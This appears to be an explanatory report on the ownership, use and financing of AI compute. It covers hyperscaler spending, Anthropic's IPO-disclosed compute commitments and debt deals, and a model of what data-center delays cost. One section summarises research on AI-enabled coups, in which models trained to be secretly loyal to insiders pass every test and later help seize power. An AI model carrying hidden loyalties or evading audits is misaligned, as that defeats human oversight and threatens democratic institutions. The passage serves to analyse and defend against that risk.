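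Few companies could match what the five are spending. In 2025 Microsoft's capital expenditure was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, and Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Amazon spent the most, though a large minority of that went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. The total was well over $400 billion. It had grown by 70 percent a year in recent years, and the companies' guidance suggested that this would continue, which would bring it above $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that AI investment by all companies was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. AI investment was already using up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

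### Who uses the chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI added a dataset on use, which covers research, training and inference at five frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
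| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI's figure is among the better supported. The company disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that power into chips. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gave a very similar result of 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW.

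Google DeepMind's figure involves the most guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that 69 percent of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent of the whole. Nobody outside Google can say whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

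OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's operating compute depends on how long new chips take to install. Epoch AI estimated in May that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the three developers used 22 percent of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the share was 30 percent. Assuming three months, adding the laboratories inside Google and Meta raises the share to about 38 percent.

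Much of the rest has little to do with chatbots. Meta uses about half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, supporting an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Google uses some of its chips in similar ways. Other chips go to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, image generation, biology and robotics.

It is also sometimes hard to separate a chip's owner from its user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. This may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total, partly because OpenAI cannot move those chips to research.

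### When the developers run out of room

OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. Suppose the two companies start with 20 percent of the total, the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025, and both trends continue. Their share then grows by a third each year, and after t years it is

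20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles to 40 percent after 2.4 years and passes 80 percent after 4.8 years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the result is very sensitive to the growth rates. If the world total grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, while the two developers' computing power keeps quadrupling, their share doubles in about a year and a half. If the computing power of all five developers in the table grew a third faster than the world total, their combined share would pass 80 percent in about two and a half years.

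Taking over that capacity would be expensive. Other customers have reserved much of it under long-term contracts, and Meta and Google would have to give up chips they use to earn substantial advertising revenue.

Once the developers used nearly all the chips, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total. For it to keep quadrupling, global investment in AI would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. If investment started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, equal to about 7 percent of world output in 2026. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically by then. Otherwise the developers' growth would slow but not stop, because even a flat budget would add chips for years and each generation of chips is better than the last.

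### How owners can use their position

Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. A shortage raises prices in any market, so this increase doesn't show that one owner can set the price. The terms an owner agrees with a single customer are better evidence of bargaining power. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20 percent of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Microsoft kept the rest but also paid for the computing. Since a wider renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received nothing from those sales.

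When chips are scarce, the companies that own them also decide who has to wait. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in January 2026 that the company was giving new chips first to its own products, such as Copilot, and to its research teams. She said Microsoft's cloud business would have grown faster if it had received all the new chips.

Some owners take a stake in a customer as payment for computing power or as a condition of providing it. SpaceX agreed to share its Colossus data centers with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and received an option to buy Cursor as part of the deal. More often, the owner invests cash and the developer spends much of it on the owner's cloud. Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that Microsoft invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI, in a partnership that made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. They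 also found that most of the leading Western AI startups had Nvidia, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet or Microsoft as an investor.

A cloud company with its own AI models can favor them without turning customers away, because its lab gets computing at cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's latest TPUs cost 44 percent less per hour to own and run than comparable Nvidia chips. DeepMind also doesn't have to pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind may pay less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour, under half the price of renting Nvidia chips. The even split of Google's chips between its cloud and its other uses does not prove favoritism, since outside customers get a large part of the fleet.

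Finally, an owner can end service. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. A private company was enforcing its terms of service on the military of a state at war. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) calls such decisions private governance and argues that they threaten people's rights most when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, the decision is opaque and nobody can effectively review it.

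### Economies of scale

These powers matter more when customers have few owners and models to choose from, and Korinek and Vipra argue that the economics of AI push the market in that direction. Training a frontier model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, while serving one more user is cheap. The developer with the most users therefore has the lowest training cost per user and can charge the least. A single model can also plan holidays, edit text and find errors in code, so a developer can sell the result of one training run in many industries.

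Spending on the training compute needed to stay at the frontier has grown about threefold a year. If the market yields a yearly profit of M before training costs, and each developer must spend F a year to keep up, at most M/F developers can survive. When F triples, this maximum falls unless M triples too. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether M or F would grow faster. They also warned that the software loop, in which AI improves AI, could put the leading developer too far ahead for rivals to catch up.

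Digital platforms such as social networks competed fiercely and lost money heavily for years before one or a few companies won each market. AI lacks one cause of that outcome, because a person using ChatGPT gains little when others join, but users are just as reluctant to switch.

The number of competitors grew for the first few years. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead when Korinek and Vipra circulated a draft in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users in blind comparisons were expected to prefer the top model to the fourth-ranked one only 58 percent of the time.

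By 2026 the evidence was more mixed. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 budget, which few newcomers could afford. Revenue, though, was growing at least as fast as costs. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Korinek and Vipra had cited xAI, which reached third place within 17 months of its founding, to show that anyone with enough money could enter. But in 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire first data center to Anthropic. Although xAI was also expanding its second, leasing chips to a stronger rival looks more like the start of a shake-out than evidence of easy entry.

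When one company owns both chips and models, concentration becomes more likely if the company withholds computing power from rival developers. Common ownership can also lower prices, because an integrated company adds one profit margin where two separate companies would add two.

### Seizing political power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument from markets to politics. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. If AI outperformed humans at this work, that cooperation would no longer be needed, and a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

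A head of state or military commander could seize power by replacing staff with AI systems that obey only them. The leaders of an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to them. Military systems built on those models could then pass every test and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use the models' superior planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to gain power gradually.

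The number of chips limits how many AI workers such a group could run. If one H100 could do the work of one person, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could have done the work of 1.7 million people, more than the roughly 1.3 million on active duty in the US military. If one person's work took 1,000 H100s, the same compute could have done the work of only 1,700 people.

The scenario also requires AI that can either control physical force or seize power without it, and armed forces may be slow to give software control of weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup and check them for secret loyalties. If auditors can reliably find such loyalties, much of the danger from AI companies goes away, but alignment researchers cannot yet promise reliable detection.

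### What limits the owners

Rivalry among the owners has protected their customers fairly well so far. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft could use its exclusive position "to strangle OpenAI", but OpenAI has since added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon as suppliers. According to The Guardian's sources, the Israeli unit moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's. But moving stored recordings is much easier than replacing a gigawatt of AI chips during a shortage, so large developers get the least protection from rivalry when chips are scarcest.

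Competition would also help protect against a coup, since rivals with similar models could detect and resist an attempt. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This protection would fail if one developer got far ahead of the rest, which the software loop might allow.

Some chip owners depend on their largest customers nearly as much as those customers depend on them. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. By Epoch AI's estimates, about half the Nvidia computing power that Oracle bought in the first three quarters of 2025 went to one site serving OpenAI, and Anthropic may have used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of that year. An owner that dropped such a customer would have to replace it quickly,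 because idle chips lose value every month. Finding a replacement would not have been hard in 2026, but it would be in a glut, and the customers would then have the stronger bargaining position.

Separate ownership is also a useful check on a developer's leaders, because a cloud company could switch off the chips running an AI workforce that was trying to seize power. Google, Meta and SpaceX own chips and direct the models that run on them, so no outside chip owner could shut those models down.

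Antitrust law has had little effect on these arrangements. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024, and British, European and American authorities issued a joint warning that July. But a partnership can bring influence without a merger. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a license, while Inflection remained formally independent. A year later, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under the country's merger rules.

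Chip ownership also does not look extreme by the usual measure. American regulators add up the squares of all companies' market shares, and their 2023 guidelines call a market highly concentrated when the sum exceeds 1,800. If Google owns 25 percent of AI chips, Meta owns about 11 percent and the other three hyperscalers split another 35 percent evenly, the sum is about 1,200. The market for renting large clusters is narrower and probably more concentrated, since Meta has no cloud business and Google keeps many of its chips for itself. But companies do not break any rule by growing through buying more chips than their rivals.

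The strongest check on a company is the state. Data centers are large, immobile buildings that depend on public grids, and a government can tax them, regulate them or send in the police. The American president can also use the Defense Production Act to make companies put government orders first. As long as soldiers are human and obey the government, computing power cannot protect a chip owner from them. But state force does not protect against a coup by someone who already commands it. If a head of state had a loyal AI workforce, the chip owners' ability to end service would be one of the few remaining checks, provided the government had not already taken over the data centers.

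## How Anthropic secures computing power

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had committed to leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Both figures come from the prospectus for its initial public offering, filed on October 26, 2026 and amended on November 2 and 10, as reported in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). A developer that owns little hardware can secure computing power by promising to pay for it over many years. Other companies then borrow against that promise to buy the chips and construct the buildings.

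### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments came to $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of that is for compute and related infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the amounts for SpaceX and for chips Anthropic leases directly.

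| Supplier or type | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Chips leased directly | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | five-year lease |

These come to about $522 billion. The rest includes deals with smaller cloud companies, such as Nscale and Lambda, and long-term contracts for buildings and power.

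The three hyperscaler contracts are take-or-pay, which means Anthropic pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it owes them the difference. It can cancel the Microsoft contract only block by block, for capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic warns investors that they could put their own computing needs first. To depend on them less, it has begun to lease chips itself and have partners run them in dedicated data centers, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. It secures data center capacity early and defers the larger investments in chips. Because Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, it can lease a building in 2026 and fill it with whichever of these chips are available when the building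 is ready.

Anthropic's longest contracts are for power. Some of its agreements for dedicated power and data centers run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year and no cap on the fuel costs the supplier can pass on. Some planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center operator's power purchases.

Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom, by contrast, last five years. Global Data Center Hub points out that a lender can fall back on the chips if a chip lease fails, but has no such fallback with a gas plant that has a single customer. Without a grid connection to reach other buyers, a plant would depend on Anthropic, or a successor at the same site, for two decades.

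### Why published totals range from $475 billion to $900 billion

The October version of the prospectus left the total blank, so reporters added up different parts of the total. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. Of this, $389.9 billion was for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which matches the table above except that Google's minimum was then $114.5 billion. Including leased chips raised Kahn's total to as much as $750 billion.

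In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. The prospectus listed $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of unstarted leases as of the end of June, plus about $245 billion of later agreements. These add up to $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so a somewhat lower total is reasonable.

Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of commitments with an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google chips between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves the chip spending out of its own table of obligations. Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, but that can't be right, because Anthropic then had only about $55 billion of purchase commitments and $50 billion of leases that hadn't started.

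Anthropic left the figure blank until November 2, when it reported $895.4 billion, and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. Some of the increase since October comes from new contract terms. Google's minimum alone rose by almost $7 billion in a week, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

The $900.9 billion figure excludes compute contracts without a fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the November 2 total of $895.4 billion is for arrangements that Anthropic or a supplier may be able to end, or that begin only if certain conditions are met, which leaves about $682 billion that is hard to get out of.

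### Fixed payments and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to spend far more on compute than its customers have committed to spend with it. Usage-based fees brought in $26.3 billion, or 79 percent of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to 15 percent of what it owes for compute in the year from October 2026. It has been offering discounts to business customers who sign non-cancelable multi-year contracts.

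Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion at a yearly rate. The ratio of commitments to annualized revenue is therefore

900.9 / 67.8 = 13.3

At that rate, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue, and the part that is hard to get out of equals 10 years. But the payments run until 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the first twelve months and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year through 2030, so revenue has to grow a good deal before the end of 2027.

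Anthropic's revenue had been growing much faster than that would require, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third. But quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had returned to an operating loss.

Anthropic could survive a long pause in growth. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. On November 18, it announced that it was selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, which brings in about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). If revenue and non-compute spending (about $23 billion a year) stayed at their third-quarter levels, Anthropic could meet its commitments until about the spring of 2030 without borrowing. If revenue fell by half, the money would last until early 2029. These dates are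 rough because the exact timing of the payments after the first year is not public.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that a developer has to order compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. Its commitments have grown more than eightfold since then, so his remark is weak evidence about its 2026 contracts.

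By then OpenAI was planning to spend more relative to its revenue than Anthropic was. Stargate, its data center venture with SoftBank, Oracle and others, began in January 2025 with a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, about 70 times the $20 billion of annualized revenue it expected at the end of that year. By February 2026 OpenAI had given investors a lower target of about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. That was 24 times its annualized revenue, which had just passed $25 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic's payments through 2030 are less than seven times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's figures are plans, while Anthropic's are contracts.

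### Research takes most of the compute

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of revenue, down from 160 percent in 2025. Press accounts differ on how that money was split. Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research computing, which add up to $12.1 billion, more than the total spent. The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's entire research and development expense, which would include salaries.

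Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion went to serving customers. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion, or 27 percent, is consistent with that estimate and leaves about $6.5 billion, or 73 percent, for research, training and Anthropic's own use of its models.

Customers paid nearly seven dollars for every dollar Anthropic spent serving them, so serving existing customers is profitable. The risk is in research, which has to produce models good enough to keep those customers and attract many more. If revenue fell, Anthropic could train fewer models and use the chips for something else, but under take-or-pay contracts it would still have to pay for them.

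In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute bill jumped to $9.86 billion, or 58 percent of revenue. About half of it, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments, which the company told investors "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. It named this spending and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations as main reasons for its $567 million operating loss.

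### The price of SpaceX's chips

Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX shows what a developer will pay for chips that are already running. The investment site inter.capital reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for access to the Colossus and Colossus 2 data centers, and that either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Colossus holds 220,000 Nvidia chips and draws 300 MW, according to *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute*. With 730 hours in a month, and counting only those chips, the price per chip-hour is

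$1.25 billion / (220,000 × 730) = $7.78

That is almost three times the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100. The figure is an upper estimate, because the contract also covers an undisclosed number of chips at Colossus 2. Some of the chips may also be newer models that each do the work of several H100s. At $2.74 an hour, $1.25 billion would rent about 625,000 H100s for a month. Anthropic would therefore be paying the market price if Colossus 2 and the newer chips added the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s.

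Power consumption gives a rough lower limit on SpaceX's margin on this contract. Colossus and Colossus 2 together had about 1.25 GW in November 2026. If Anthropic had all of both sites, it would be paying $12 billion a year per gigawatt, 40 percent more than the $8.5 billion that a typical hyperscaler's data center costs in Epoch AI's model. SpaceX uses some of the capacity itself, so its margin is probably larger.

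Anthropic had few alternatives. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes its choice of SpaceX to the amount of computing capacity offered, which smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius could not match. The short notice period also has some value for Anthropic because it limits the further payments it is committed to under this contract to about $3.75 billion at any time. But SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, can take the chips back just as quickly.

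Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX through October, which raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. If those deals carry the same notice period, SpaceX accounts for more than half of the $213.8 billion that Anthropic describes as terminable or conditional.

### How lenders paid for $34.5 billion of chips

Anthropic's direct leases differ because someone has to buy the chips first. In June 2026, investors led by Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms, committed to lend $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. Epoch AI describes the deal in detail.

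AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction, borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Apollo's Atlas SP Partners owns the company and put in another $0.8 billion, as Zhang Yaqi (2026) reported in *以担保换订单*. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the hardware that secures it. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the debt over the five years.

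The debt comes in three classes. Banks bought $6 billion of class A1, which pays one percentage point more than US Treasury bonds. Insurers and other institutions bought $24 billion of class A2 at 5.75 percent. The last $4.5 billion, class B, pays 8.5 percent because its holders are repaid last and have no guarantee.

Broadcom, which makes the TPUs with Google, guarantees the A1 and A2 classes of debt. If Anthropic stops paying rent, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If the sale does not cover that debt, Broadcom pays the rest, reportedly up to $29 billion.

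Ignoring interest, if Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get back their $30 billion and Broadcom would pay nothing. The B lenders would get $2 billion and lose $2.5 billion, and Atlas would lose its whole investment. If the racks sold for $20 billion instead, Broadcom would owe $10 billion and the B lenders would lose everything. The A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the racks were almost worthless or if Broadcom could not pay.

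Class B debt pays 8.5 percent interest and class A2 pays 5.75 percent, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because A2 lenders also accept a lower rate in return for being repaid before B lenders.

In October, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a second deal, in which a similar company will buy chips for Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom again supports the debt that gets repaid first.

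Broadcom also lends to Anthropic more directly. Under a March 2026 agreement, it will accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for rent on chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9 percent, a dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to $1.56. That rate is well above the 5.75 percent on class A2, but the notes let Anthropic run the chips before it has to pay for them.

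Anthropic also needs buildings to house the chips. Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centers, is leasing five sites for Anthropic. The sites have 1.43 GW of capacity for computing hardware. Separate companies own them and have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. At Lake Mariner, one of the five, the developer TeraWulf constructs the buildings, Fluidstack pays TeraWulf rent under a ten-year lease, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

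Google's support at Lake Mariner starts only when each lease starts, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. The debt carries 7.75 percent interest, a rate that Epoch AI attributes to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

### Whether suppliers are financing a bubble

Many of the companies that sell compute to Anthropic also fund it. Alphabet owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in June 2026, according to Zhang Yaqi. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon invested $8 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and provides a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. A supplier that funds a customer can report strong sales for as long as the funding lasts, even if the customer never earns enough to pay for what it buys.

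Broadcom is the most exposed. It had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in early May 2026, and the rating agency S&P Global judged the June guarantee mildly negative for its credit. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW for frontier developers by 2028, which could require up to $700 billion of chips. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of that amount as in the first deal, its guarantees would total almost $600 billion, though its exposure would fall as the developers repaid the debt.

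The guarantee is also weakest when lenders are most likely to need it, because a collapse in demand for AI could at once stop Anthropic's payments, lower the resale price of the racks and cut Broadcom's own sales. Some investors who bid for the June debt had not seen Anthropic's financial results, according to a Financial Times report cited by Zhang Yaqi.

The usual reply is that the demand is real. Saanya Ojha's *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* points out that use of Anthropic's services grew 80-fold in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and that the company was limiting customers' use because it lacked chips. Anthropic's revenue supports this. Although its suppliers are among its customers, it took in $33 billion in nine months, mostly from businesses that pay for what they use. Those businesses may still decide the models aren't worth the price, and their contracts make it easy to leave.

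Epoch AI argues that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for the TPUs and the Fluidstack sites, a program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The B lenders put in $4.5 billion with no guarantee from Broadcom. Each deal also gives later lenders a record of prices and payments, which should make the next deal easier.

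Events since Epoch AI published this claim in August 2026 support it. The $63 billion deal was nearly twice the size of the first. Anthropic also sold more shares than planned, at a price above the $70 to $78 it had proposed a few days earlier.

This could still be a bubble, since bubbles also need willing lenders. The evidence from 2026 strongly supports Epoch AI's argument that developers can raise the money. Whether investors get it back depends on whether revenue grows enough to cover payments that average $117 billion a year from late 2027. Lenders could lose confidence well before Anthropic ran out of cash. New construction would then slow, and the B lenders, Broadcom and the owners of half-finished sites would be among the first to lose money.

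## What a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data center

A data center earns nothing until it has power, however well funded it is. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues published a financial model of the same 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. They estimate that an American site would be worth about $10 billion, and that opening a year late would reduce that value by roughly $550 million, more than if its electricity price doubled.

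### What goes into the model

The hypothetical site belongs to a hyperscaler, which pays for it out of its own profits and fills it with Nvidia GB200 chips, the usual choice for large projects in 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add up its revenue, operating costs, taxes and capital spending over twelve years, with new chips every four. They then add a terminal value for what the site is still worth at the end, which they set at eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. A discount rate of 6 percent a year after inflation converts later sums into today's money, so a dollar that arrives in t years counts as

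1 / 1.06^t

dollars now.

The revenue estimate starts from a price of $10 an hour for each chip. CoreWeave's price in May 2026 for customers without a long contract was $10.50, the lowest on the market. Customers use 70 percent of the available hours. Cooling and electrical losses take 13 percent of the 100 MW, and 90 percent of the rest goes to the servers that hold the AI chips, which leaves 78 MW. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, as at Stargate Abilene, there is room for about 39,000 of them. With 730 hours in a month, they bring in

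39,000 × $10 × 0.70 × 730 = $199 million a month

which agrees with the paper's figure of nearly $200 million. Revenue then falls as newer chips appear, and could drop to tens of millions a month before the owner replaces the old ones.

The results average two scenarios. In one, an American site waits 30 months for a grid connection. In the other, it opens after 18 months on gas-fired generators and moves to the grid later. The average wait is 24 months, which the paper gives as the time to power for the United States.

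| Change at the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
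| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

The losses from delay rise unevenly because the model discounts by whole years. An extra month can push a chip purchase worth billions into the next year, which makes the delay look cheaper than it is.

### Why waiting costs more than expensive power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use an American electricity price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, running the full 100 MW without a break costs

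100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.075 = $65.7 million a year

A new site takes in about $2.4 billion a year. Electricity costs less than 3 percent of that, and one month's revenue would pay for three years of power. Electricity's share rises as the chips age and bring in less revenue, and it would be 11 percent if revenue fell to $50 million a month.

A delay doesn't destroy a year's revenue. The site still runs for twelve years, but nearly everything it earns and spends comes a year later. At 6 percent, moving $10 billion back by a year costs

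$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) = $566 million

which is very close to the model's result. The cost of delay therefore comes almost entirely from the discount rate and the size of the total, not from anything peculiar to AI.

For a frontier developer, the loss is probably larger. A company that gets its chips late also trains its next model late, and may lose customers to a rival whose chips arrived on time. A builder that borrows owes interest before it collects any rent. But a late site can open with better chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that each new generation of chips earns about as much per watt as the last, because they found that the increase in work per watt roughly offsets the fall in the price of that work. An error of a few percentage points in either trend would change the result considerably.

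The table also shows how much more the owner could pay for electricity to open a year earlier. The owner would break even paying 2.2 times the usual price, or almost 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, for the whole life of the site. If the site needed the expensive power for only the first year or two, the owner could pay several times more than that.

### Revenue outweighs everything else

A 5 percent increase in revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5 percent, because costs stay the same and most of the extra revenue is profit. At that ratio, overestimating revenue by just over 3 percent overstates the site's value by as much as a year's delay reduces it.

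The $10 price may well be too high by more than that. A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour it would bring in $6.85 an hour. If the same ratio held for so large a change, the lower price would cut the site's value by more than half. GB200s are better at inference than their H100-equivalent count suggests, which justifies some premium, but large customers with long contracts pay less than the on-demand price.

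Lower revenue would also change the ranking of the risks, because the cost of a delay shrinks with the value of the site while the electricity bill stays the same. If revenue were about 11 percent lower, the site would be worth about $8.1 billion, and a year's delay would cost no more than a doubling of the electricity price. Time therefore matters most only in a market where chips earn very high rents, which is a fair description of 2026. A year's delay is also much more common than a doubling of the electricity price.

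### How build times reorder the countries

Before any allowance for war, the United Arab Emirates ranks first among the ten countries, with a site there worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. The United States is second, followed by Finland, Canada and India, and Germany is last. The United States would rank first if its projects took nine months less and fifth if they took a year longer. India would rise to second if it built a year faster.

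The rankings shift this much because the countries are close. A year's delay costs about 5.5 percent of the value, which is enough to put the United States behind India, so the countries in second to fifth place are all within about that much of each other.

The build times are too imprecise to rank countries whose estimates are so close. American projects tracked by Epoch AI took an average of 13 months to open with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these to 18 and 30 months, partly because queues had grown and partly because the sample probably favors fast projects. Their estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India relies mainly on two data centers built by one company, Colt. The build times also exclude the time before a project has its main permits, so they understate the total delay in countries where permits take years.

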